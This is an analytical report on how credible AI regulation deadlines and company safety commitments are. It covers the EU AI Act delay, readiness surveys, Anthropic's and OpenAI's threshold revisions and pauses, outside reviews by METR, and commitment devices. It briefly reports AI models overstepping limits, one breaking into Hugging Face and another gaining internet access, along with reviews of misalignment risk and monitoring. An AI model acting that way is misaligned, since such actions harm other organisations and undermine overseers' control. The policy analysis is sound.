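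Ethisphere's survey came closest to asking about regulatory uncertainty, which only 2 percent of respondents named as the obstacle to responsible AI adoption. Most worried about accuracy and leaking confidential material, and Ethisphere concluded that these teams were not waiting for the EU. But the question was about adopting AI, not preparing for the AI Act. A compliance chief who worried about accuracy could also have postponed the company's work to comply with the Act.

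### German firms before and after

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, commissions a yearly telephone survey of about 600 companies with at least 20 employees, weighted to represent the whole economy. Bitkom lobbies for changes to the AI Act, but its sampling is better than in any of the three surveys above.

Silicon Saxony's *One in four companies is dealing with the AI Act* (2024) reports that in the summer of 2024, 24 percent of companies had looked into the Act or were doing so, and another 24 percent had never heard of it. Of the next two rounds, one came before the delay and one after. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) gives the figures for 2025, and dpa-AFX's *Mehrheit der Unternehmen nutzt KI* (2026), a news agency report, gives those for 2026.

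| | July–August 2025 | Published September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using AI | 36% | 57% |
| Say the Act affects them as users of AI | 23% | More than a third |
| Still checking whether it affects them | 30% | About a third |
| Affected companies that expect high or very high effort | 93% | 89% |
| Average number of high-risk systems at affected companies | 1.5 | 2 |
| Say the Act does German companies more harm than good | 56% | Two thirds |

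More companies now say the AI Act affects them, so they evidently did not forget about it after legislators delayed it. But that share has grown roughly in line with the use of AI, probably because more companies have AI systems that the law could apply to. The share still checking whether the Act affects them has not fallen. Two years after it entered into force, about a third of companies don't know whether it covers them, and they can hardly have formed a careful view of whether its deadline will hold.

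Bitkom's published results don't cover whether companies expected the date to hold or how much they were spending. Even if Bitkom had asked, the survey might have missed a moderate change, because only 138 of the companies in the 2025 round said the Act affected them. With two separate samples of that size, a fall of less than about 12 points in the share expecting the date to hold could easily be due to chance. The survey would therefore detect a 20-point drop, like the one in the earlier worked example, but not the 5-point drop in the version where missing standards partly excuse the delay. Interviewing the same companies twice would detect smaller changes, because each company would be compared with itself.

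### What banks said they needed

Banks are among the firms most exposed to the high-risk rules. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents them, said in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (January 2026) that its members were working towards August 2026 and would continue to do so. This suggests that the industry had not always disbelieved the date.

AFME supported a delay but disliked the Commission's version, which tied the start date to when standards or guidelines became available. The guidelines were due in at least two parts, so firms could have faced "multiple unknown compliance deadlines", each perhaps only six months after a document with no known publication date. AFME wanted a fixed date of 2 December 2027, and asked legislators to separate the delay from the rest of the package so that firms would know the date sooner. BVDW, a German digital-economy association,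 also welcomed the delay but complained that its complicated mechanism made planning harder.

AFME also asked for a further extension if the final standards and guidelines were not complete by the end of 2026. Legislators gave it the fixed date but not this clause. Most of the standards are still missing, so the clause would now almost certainly be about to delay the December 2027 date. The request is understandable from a bank's point of view, but it would mostly have assured banks that they would not be caught unready, while making the date less certain.

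*EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that banks welcomed the extra time when Parliament approved the delay in June. How they used that time is less clear. SBS, which sells banking software, says that most banks heard about the delay and "switched off". But SBS is urging banks to pay attention, so it has a reason to say this, and no survey of banks seems to confirm it.

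Most public statements on using the extra time are recommendations. DataIQ's *EU AI Act Delays Offer Financial Services More Time, Not Less Responsibility* suggested that banks and insurers fit their AI governance into the rules they already follow. The Bavarian employers' association vbw advised its members in *Die KI-Verordnung nach dem KI-Omnibus* (2026) that the need to act had only been postponed. A member who followed this advice might well do less in 2026 while fully believing the new date, an example of the timing effect.

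The firm ADC, quoted by CFOtech UK, recommended starting now with logging, clear responsibilities and testable models, since these would make it cheaper to adapt to the final standards. The advice is sensible even for a company that doubts the deadline will hold.

Deloitte's British arm called another delay to the deadlines "highly unlikely", but acknowledged that nobody had explained what would happen if the standards were still missing. Advisers have an interest in clients taking deadlines seriously, so this view probably overstates how confident firms themselves are that the dates will hold.

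### Certainty or lost credibility

The public argument began in the summer of 2025, before there was a proposal. In a July open letter, business leaders asked for a two-year pause "to address the uncertainty this situation is creating", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025). They wanted the pause to give companies time to comply and legislators time for "further simplification of the new rules".

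Those two aims conflict, because companies have little reason to prepare for rules that legislators plan to rewrite. In March 2026, after the Commission had proposed a delay, Kilian (2026) testified to the German parliament for a body of more than 650 AI companies and experts that there was still considerable uncertainty about how to put the Act into practice. Responses were more positive after legislators agreed on fixed dates in May. The law firm Travers Smith, in *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* (2026), welcomed "some much-needed certainty", and Bitkom said that the new dates gave companies more legal certainty.

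The business leaders therefore had a point about a delay that legislators had settled. But they left out the period before that, when companies did not know whether the proposed deadline would replace the old one.

The settlement did not end requests for more time. Bitkom asked in the same statement for the transparency deadlines to be postponed. At the end of July, two days before those duties began, Bitkom (2026) complained that the guidance had come so late that the two-year transition had in effect given companies no time. Bitkom might have asked for a postponement anyway, but lobbies have little to lose by requesting another delay when they have just obtained one.

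On the other side, Foster (2025), in *Why the European Commission cannot (and should not) seek to turn back*, argued that merely raising the idea of a pause so late had confused companies that were preparing and undermined the EU's credibility. Foster, who works for the public affairs consultancy Kreab, did not object to delay itself, but thought the EU should have decided by early 2025 so that companies knew what to expect. He was writing mainly about the duties for general-purpose models. Those duties began on time, which should have at least partly repaired any damage there.

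That June, Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, similarly told EU ministers that the discussion about a delay had already had "a negative impact on the willingness of companies to engage with the process", according to IAPP. At the same meeting, she said the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the Act. Her testimony deserves some weight because the Commission talks to companies constantly and she was admitting harm from a debate she had helped to prolong.

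The German survey from a few weeks later shows no such retreat. Only 11 percent of companies said they had not yet looked at the Act, whereas in 2024 about 69 percent had never heard of it, had not yet started on it or did not intend to. Bitkom worded the questions differently in the two surveys, so the true change is probably smaller. Reading about a law also takes little effort, so companies could have become better informed but less willing to spend money, which would fit both the survey and Virkkunen's remark.

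Kai Zenner, who runs the office of a German member of the European Parliament, told IAPP that the worst outcome would be for the EU to look as if it gave up its plans whenever it met "a little bit of opposition". His worry is that the delay could make the EU's other promises less credible, which none of these surveys tested. The privacy lawyer Eduardo Ustaran thought a pause might help everyone but warned companies that it would be unwise to conclude they could ignore the Act.

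Consumer and rights groups opposed a delay for a different reason. Kroet (2025), in *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*, reported on a letter in which more than 50 organisations, including Access Now and the European consumer organisation BEUC, argued that a delay would weaken accountability and that there was no credible evidence that deregulation was needed. Readiness surveys don't measure how much protection people would lose during a sixteen-month delay. The groups were right, though, that the evidence for needing a delay was thin, because a survey showing that firms are unprepared does not show whether they need more time or more pressure to comply.

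Erixon, of the trade policy think tank ECIPE, opposed the delay for the opposite reason. *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?* argued that a pause only postpones a bad law, which the EU should cancel and replace with a better one. Raposo reached much the same verdict on the final package a year later. The German surveys give them some support. In September 2026, nearly all affected companies still expected a heavy workload, and opinion of the Act had worsened since the earlier survey.

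But Erixon also accepted that extra time could help if it produced clearer standards and guidance, and most of that work has yet to be done. Cancelling the Act would have hurt companies that had prepared early more than any postponement would.

### Why so few were ready

Two popular explanations for firms' low readiness before the delay are that they never believed the August 2026 deadline would hold, and that they believed it but couldn't finish preparing without the technical standards. If disbelief was the main cause, the postponement proved the doubters right, and the EU now needs to convince them that it will keep the December 2027 deadline. If missing standards were the main cause, publishing them should get firms to prepare without the EU having to prove its resolve.

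The German data suggest that missing standards don't fully explain why companies were unprepared. In 2025, 23 percent of companies said the Act affected them as users of AI, and only 1 percent as providers. The standards are mainly for providers, who have to design and document the systems. An employer that uses a high-risk system to assess its staff has to oversee it, keep records and tell workers about it, and can do most of this with its supplier's instructions. Missing standards therefore excuse a supplier's lack of preparation much more than an employer's. An unprepared employer didn't necessarily doubt the deadline, since many companies were still working out whether the law applied to them.

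One way to distinguish firms held up only by missing standards from those expecting another postponement is to look at work that needs no standard and has little value outside the Act. For example, a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before selling a high-risk system, and employers could draft the notices to their workers. A firm held up only by standards should do these things as the deadline approaches, while a firm that expects another postponement should leave them. Counting AI inventories would be less useful, because both kinds of firm have a use for one.

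Surveys could also ask firms how likely they think it is that the high-risk rules will apply on 2 December 2027, and what they would do differently this quarter if they were certain of it. A firm that puts the chance at 40 percent and would hire three people if it were certain is holding back because it doubts the date, while a firm that gives the same estimate but would change nothing has some other reason for waiting.

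If the standards come out one at a time, firms' responses will help show whether they were waiting for standards or doubted the deadline. Suppose the standard on record-keeping appears in March and the one on accuracy in September. Firms that were waiting for standards should start on record-keeping in March and leave accuracy until later. Firms that doubted the deadline might take the March publication as a sign that the date will hold. If so, they should speed up their work on both.

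Firms' memories of what they were doing in the summer of 2025 will not be reliable after a delay that many of them wanted. Dated records, such as compliance budgets, job adverts for AI-governance staff and contracts with outside assessors, would better show when firms started and stopped work. A researcher could compare these records month by month with the Commission's denial of a delay in July 2025, its proposal for one that November and the deal in May 2026.

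## Company safety thresholds: promises kept, revised and deferred

Even firms that doubt the December 2027 deadline know its date, but most safety promises from the largest AI developers have no date. These companies have promised to act when their models become capable enough to be dangerous, and nobody knows in advance when that will be.

A frontier safety threshold combines an evaluation, a trigger level and a promised response. The developer tests a model for some dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, and decides beforehand what result would be alarming. If a model reaches that level, the developer promises to respond. It might filter what users can ask, guard the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) or halt training until the safeguards are ready. The response is due when

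C ≥ L

where C is the capability that the test finds and L is the trigger level.

A developer that wants more time can raise L, or redefine the test so that C comes out lower. It can also accept that a model has reached L but add the safeguard late. It can do any of these without announcing a delay, and each can be reasonable. For example, tests go out of date, and a model that passes every written exam in biology may still be little help in a laboratory.

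A threshold also doesn't constrain a developer while its models are far below it. A promise to halt gets harder to keep as a model nears the threshold, because by then the developer has paid for most of the training and its rivals are probably close behind. Keeping the promise in years when no model came near the threshold is therefore weak evidence that the developer will halt when a model reaches it.

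### A deadline for writing thresholds down

One company promise did have a deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Each company was supposed to state in its framework what level of risk would be intolerable, and promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Four more companies signed later.

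By March 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework. Meta and Amazon did so in the last week or so before the summit. Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu were among the eight that had not. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft on the day the summit opened and said a final version would follow within three months. The final version came out in August, about three months late, and xAI faced no visible penalty for the delay.

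Most of the leading developers met the date, but many left out much of what would have made the promise useful. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the French nonprofit SaferAI graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice from every framework would have scored only 52 percent. One of the most common gaps was the lack of any stated capability level at which the company would pause development.

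In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies each made as many as eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani wrote a detailed scoring guide and applied it to each company's public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

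A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have some reason not to reveal their security measures to potential attackers. The average of 53 percent therefore mixes broken promises with promises that companies kept without saying so. SaferAI's study is newer but grades what companies wrote rather than what they did. Both studies came out before the 2026 revisions, which changed the promises.

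### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. According to PC Gamer, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also say the old policy included a commitment to pause. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

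In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum gap between full evaluations from three months to six. It also added an escape clause allowing it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. In that case, Anthropic would publicly acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

The first serious test came in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for helping to make biological weapons, so it turned on the next level of safeguards as a precaution. In doing so, the company kept its promise and arguably went beyond it. But eight days earlier, it had made the security standard for that level easier to meet by narrowing it so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

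The largest change came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause on its own whenever its safeguards fell behind. It now separates what it recommends for the whole industry from what it plans to do itself. Its own plans go into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. It also promised regular risk reports, some with outside review. *Time* reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

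Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that the capability levels had proved more ambiguous than it expected, because tests could show that a model was near a level without settling whether it had reached it. It also said that governments had moved slowly, and that one company probably couldn't provide some of the strongest safeguards alone.

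These reasons are all plausible, but they support different changes. Ambiguous tests are a reason to write clearer triggers or to act earlier. Competition is a reason to drop the pause however clear the test is, but competition was not new in 2026. To use the distinction from the gold standard, Anthropic abandoned the rule when it could have suspended it. It already had an escape clause for careless rivals, which it could have invoked by making the public admission the clause required.

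Anthropic has continued to revise its policy, reaching version 3.1 by 2 April and version 3.4 by 8 July. In August, its *Risk Report* (2026) listed updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. An updated threshold may be stricter or just clearer, but anyone checking whether a model has crossed it now needs to know which version applied at the time.

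### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, rated a model's risk on four levels, from low to critical. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had said it would release no model above "medium". That limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so OpenAI could still release a highly capable model if safeguards reduced its risk to medium or below.

OpenAI replaced those rules in April 2025. Its updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but no longer tracks persuasion, which the first version covered. A model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well.

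The same revision lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival already had. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

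This is an escape clause, and a better one than the EU had for its high-risk rules, because OpenAI stated the condition in advance. It does less well on the other tests for a genuine exception. Outsiders can see that a rival has released a model, but they can't easily compare the safeguards. OpenAI's own releases may have hurried the rival. The clause also has no end date, so a relaxed requirement could stay relaxed after the rival had improved its safeguards.

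In August 2026, OpenAI said that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest on its scale. By then, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. The company judged that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

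OpenAI rewrote its rules in the same month that Astra became the first model to reach their highest level, Critical, which looks bad. But it applied the old level to Astra before replacing it, and it took on stricter duties by admitting that the model was Critical when it could have redefined the test instead. OpenAI has since released Astra with stronger safeguards, so the threshold affected how it released the model but did not stop the release.

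### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each took steps in 2026 that cost them time.

| Announced or begun | Developer | What it stopped or delayed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in a two-week pause of some training | Stronger safeguards after the Hugging Face breach and the Astra assessment |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, until 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
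| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | Better security and alignment; no incident |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research, for 14 days | An experiment in limiting how fast AI improves AI |

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the August pause, and OpenAI described the September one in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Midway through the September pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in which it argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. It called full safety cases (structured arguments backed by evidence) an "aspirational north star", which is weaker than a promise.

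Anthropic's steps did not follow the kind of public crisis that preceded OpenAI's. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

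Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thought this model-based figure was slightly too low. The figure is so small because Anthropic is continuing its research during the delay, which means the training run should use better methods when it starts.

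Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because they are measuring different things. Amodei compares the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals, which the company stands to lose, while Lifland measures how much time everyone else gains. The company's loss matters more for its credibility, and a developer can prove its sincerity by accepting some loss even if the delay barely changes when dangerous AI arrives.

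The delay may also have hurt Anthropic less than it seemed to. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares, which had been on the market for less than two weeks, rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster, and some may have liked the prospect of fewer accidents.

The 14-day wait could matter more. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimated would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges. The rule covers only models that "advance the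 frontier", and Anthropic decides which models those are.

A delay is weaker evidence that a developer is careful when a careless one would probably have delayed too. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. After a model has hacked another company, a careful developer would pause with a probability of perhaps 0.95, and a careless one, under pressure from reporters and regulators, perhaps 0.8. The pause then raises the observer's belief that the developer is careful only from 0.50 to 0.54. If no incident has occurred, a careful developer might delay with probability 0.3 and a careless one with probability 0.1, so a delay raises that belief from 0.50 to 0.75. On these invented numbers, Anthropic's delay is much stronger evidence of care than either of OpenAI's.

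But a careless developer might also relabel an ordinary gap in its schedule as a pause. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining a set of models and would now use its computers for the next stage. If that possibility raises the careless developer's probability of announcing a delay from 0.1 to 0.2, the observer's belief reaches only 0.60. Another reader answered that a fake pause would throw away trust for a very small gain, at least until the last months before superintelligent AI. The uncommitted government in Barro's model keeps its early promises for much the same reason.

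Of these cases, only OpenAI's August pause offers even partial evidence that thresholds work. Anthropic delayed because it decided that the next generation needed a higher standard than the company had at the time. It did not say that a model had crossed a published level. The delay is evidence of caution, which is valuable, but a company that can wait at its own discretion can also decide not to wait.

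### What outsiders can check

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about risk, provides the best evidence on whether outsiders can check these promises. In its August report, Anthropic rated as "low" the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave "low" as their best guess. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

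The three METR reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR got much more access for its next review but could publish less of what it saw. Anthropic gave it extensive private data on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe the important redactions. The public cannot check the redacted evidence and has to trust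 METR's judgment, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had private data and could still say only that a crossing was plausible, so the public has little chance of catching a developer that wrongly says its models are below the threshold. By contrast, everybody could see that the EU had missed its August 2026 deadline.

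Outsiders can also fail to notice that a safeguard isn't running. Anthropic introduced filters in May 2025 to block help with biological weapons, but they did not cover its contractors' conversations until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public learned this from Anthropic's own risk report. As theory predicts for promises that are hard to observe, Anthropic lost no trust during the eleven months of this serious lapse, and lost some only after honestly disclosing it.

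Outside review has had some effect on what Anthropic publishes. After its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) issued an updated version and said it expected Anthropic to change the public report to match. OpenAI has also begun arranging outside review. It announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

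### Whether revision destroys credibility or repairs it

Critics of Anthropic's February revision think it damaged the credibility of other companies' commitments as well as its own. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every laboratory's safety promises worthless. If Anthropic, with its reputation for caution, can't make such a commitment, Mowshowitz asks, "why should anyone else?" Some critics also recall Anthropic employees assuring them that the policy was binding. The timing makes this worse, because Anthropic dropped the pause as its models approached the levels where it might have applied. Rivals could conclude that they can also abandon thresholds that become inconvenient.

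Anthropic's defenders can reply that the promise was never believable. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If that is true, a promise to stop alone was like a promise of zero inflation from a central bank that can't resist inflating to boost the economy. Barro and Gordon's answer was to promise only what one will do. By this argument, Anthropic replaced a promise it would have broken with several it can keep, such as publishing risk reports, one of which later revealed the gap in the bioweapon filters.

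The disagreement depends largely on how likely Anthropic was to keep the old promise. If, for example, a pause at the right moment would be worth 10 units of safety, and the new reports and reviews are worth 2 and have a 90 percent chance of happening as promised, the new measures are worth 1.8 units on average. The old promise was then worth more only if Anthropic had more than an 18 percent chance of keeping it. Someone who thought in 2025 that the chance of Anthropic pausing was about 33 percent should regard the revision as a loss, while someone who put it at 5 percent should welcome the change.

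Even the second person could ask why Anthropic didn't keep the pause and add the reports. Anthropic's best answer is that a promise people don't believe makes them doubt its other promises too. That may be true, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic had said in 2023 or 2024 that it would probably not pause alone. A company loses little by correcting a promise while nothing depends on it. Anthropic waited until competition had made the promise hard to keep, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was correcting the promise or backing out of it.

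It is harder to say whether revisions taught rivals to take their own thresholds less seriously. Anthropic added its clause about careless rivals in October 2024, and OpenAI added one six months later. OpenAI may have been imitating Anthropic, but both companies faced the same competition. If revisions were contagious, OpenAI should have treated its own thresholds more lightly after Anthropic dropped its pause. Instead, six months later, OpenAI declared a model Critical under its existing rules and paused a training run. The Hugging Face breach had a lot to do with that decision, so the decision is weak evidence against contagion, but I know of no stronger evidence that contagion occurred.

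### Government delays and company conduct

There is little evidence that governments' delays changed what AI developers did. OpenAI adopted its competitor clause in April 2025, seven months before the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment three months after that proposal, so the delay could have influenced that decision. However, the postponed rules mostly concern systems for tasks such as hiring and lending, and the EU duties that apply directly to Anthropic's models had started on time.

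Anthropic's explanation for its February revision comes closest to linking postponed laws to weaker company commitments. It complained that governments had acted slowly and that the political climate, especially in Washington, had come to favor competitiveness over safety. Anthropic has an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but the complaint also makes sense, because a promise to pause is easier to keep if the law will soon make rivals pause too. However, Anthropic was describing a law that was never passed, as in Britain, rather than one that was postponed.

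Amodei has since asked for such a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that developers must improve their models more slowly, and in November he proposed rules that would bind Anthropic's competitors as well. Anthropic also delayed its own training that month, which it would have had little reason to do if it had simply concluded from government inaction that safety promises don't matter.

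The evidence that companies respond to laws that take effect is clearer. In addition to its voluntary Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The code came out about two months late, but California's law and the EU duties the code supports began on schedule, so this case doesn't show what OpenAI would have done after a postponement. A developer that had drafted such a document and shelved it when legislators moved the date would be better evidence of a postponement's effect. New York's RAISE Act can't provide that case because its start date moved before the bill became law.

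## Evidence on ways to make a date or threshold hold

Legislatures can move their own deadlines and developers can rewrite their own thresholds. Most ideas for making this harder come from older fields, especially climate policy, where investors need to believe a promise for as long as a power station runs. Brunner, Flachsland and Marschinski (2012), in *Credible commitment in carbon policy*, reviewed several, including writing a long-term plan into law, handing decisions to an independent agency, and giving investors a financial stake in the policy. They called these approaches "palliative" and warned that a firmer commitment leaves a government less able to respond to new information.

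### Statutes and electoral systems

Perino (2008), in *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, treated legislation as a cost that a government imposes on its later self. In this model the government promises a firm a payment T for finishing a project, and each euro of payment costs the public λ. To break the promise, it has to change the law, which costs c. It therefore pays only if

λT ≤ c

A statute protects a promise only as far as it is hard to amend. Amending the AI Act's high-risk date took three institutions eight months of work, and they still chose that over keeping the date.

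The electoral system also affects how well a statute holds. Britain usually has single-party governments, so a new majority can undo the last one's work. Its Climate Change Act is meant to prevent this by combining legal targets with an independent advisory committee. In Denmark, where elections are proportional, parties negotiate long-term energy agreements that include a process for settling later disputes. Both approaches have worked so far, but Britain would have missed its first two carbon budgets without a financial crisis, high fuel prices and a change in accounting. The government set another budget in July 2016 but didn't publish its plan for meeting it until October 2017, and the plan wasn't enough to meet it.

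*Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking* finds that countries with proportional electoral rules tend to invest more in climate policy, because such rules protect governments from a backlash at the polls. This suggests that an agreement between the main party groups in the European Parliament not to reopen the December 2027 date might protect it better than another clause in the regulation would. In Britain, the next government could ignore such an agreement, so a statute and an agency would probably work better. The comparison is limited because climate policy raises voters' bills, whereas the pressure to postpone AI rules has come mainly from companies and governments.

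### Handing the decision to someone else

The standard remedy for a government's temptation to inflate is to delegate monetary policy to a central bank that cares less about the next election. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, objected that this only moves the problem, because a government that can't commit itself to low inflation can't commit itself to leaving the central bank alone either.

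In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. A board that tried to halt a valuable model might face the same threat, although this dispute wasn't about a safety threshold.

One reply to McCallum is that some arrangements are hard to undo. In *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, Giordani and Spagnolo (2001) argued that political institutions can slow or prevent the renegotiation of a delegation contract. Their example is the European Central Bank, whose independence rests on a treaty that the member states can change only unanimously. But this reply relies on institutions that are hard to change, and a government could use the same institutions to protect the policy itself.

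Perino therefore assumed that undoing a delegation is exactly as hard as undoing a specific promise. Delegation adds nothing if the best policy is known in advance, as McCallum argued, but it helps if circumstances may change, because an agency can adjust the policy for good reasons without giving in to bad ones. The government then has less to fear from binding itself, so it chooses a stronger commitment. This works only if the agency doesn't share the government's temptation and responds at least a little to new information.

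Legislators could have let an independent body postpone the high-risk duties by up to six months, but only for types of system that had no technical standard. They would then have had less reason to reopen the law. The AI Office would have been a poor choice for this role because it is part of the Commission, which proposed the delay.

After carbon prices crashed, reformers suggested that the EU delegate oversight of its carbon market to an independent authority. The EU instead adopted a rule that automatically removes allowances from auctions when the surplus gets too large. *After Monetary Policy, Climate Policy* (Grosjean, Acworth and colleagues, 2014) analyses the debate over delegation.

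### Giving prepared firms a stake

A government can also arrange to lose money if it breaks its promise. In carbon policy, for example, it could sell contracts that pay investors if the carbon price falls below an agreed level. The equivalent for an AI deadline would be to pay every firm that was ready to comply, but only if legislators postponed the deadline.

Suppose the payment is k. A firm that prepares then gets k back if the rule doesn't apply on time, and the preparation formula becomes

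p > (c − s − k)/(L − s − k)

With c = 1, L = 2 and s = 0, a payment of 0.4 lowers the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.375, so the firm that stopped preparing when p fell to 0.42 would continue. The payment has the same effect as making 40 percent of the firm's spending useful without the rule. It also gives legislators a reason to keep the date, because postponing costs them more when more firms are ready.

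No AI law appears to include such a payment. One drawback is that somebody would have to check which firms were ready. Taxpayers would also compensate companies for a delay that might be justified, such as when standards are missing. McCallum's objection also applies, because a legislature that can move a date can cancel the payment too, although courts protect money already owed better than they protect a timetable.

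### Paying to remove the temptation

In *Climate Policy Commitment Devices*, Dengler, Gerlagh and colleagues (2017) tested a costly commitment device on 120 students at Tilburg University. Three players, each representing a generation, took turns and shared two units of a resource. Taking a unit earned a player €6. If both units were left at the end, each player received €8 for a stable climate. If one was left, they had an even chance of receiving the €8, and if none was left, they did not receive it.

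A player who left a unit gained only €4 from it on average, so a selfish player would always take one. If everyone did so, they would average €4 each instead of the €8 each they could have had by taking nothing. In another version, the first player could pay €1 to stop the other two from taking anything.

| Share of the resource conserved | Without the device | With the device |
|---|---|---|
| First play | 21% | 69% |
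| After six rounds with feedback | 14% | 53% |

Groups with the device also earned more, even though using it wasted money. When players voted on which of five versions to repeat, 37 percent chose the one with the device, more than chose any other. Only 10 percent chose a version in which the first player could dictate everyone's moves for free. Players seem to have been more willing to let someone bind them if that person paid for it.

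However, experience made the first players more selfish. The share who planned to take a unit themselves rose from 41 to 67 percent. Many had apparently learned that the most profitable strategy was to restrain their successors while exempting themselves. A legislature that sets a strict date for its successors and a lenient one for itself does something similar.

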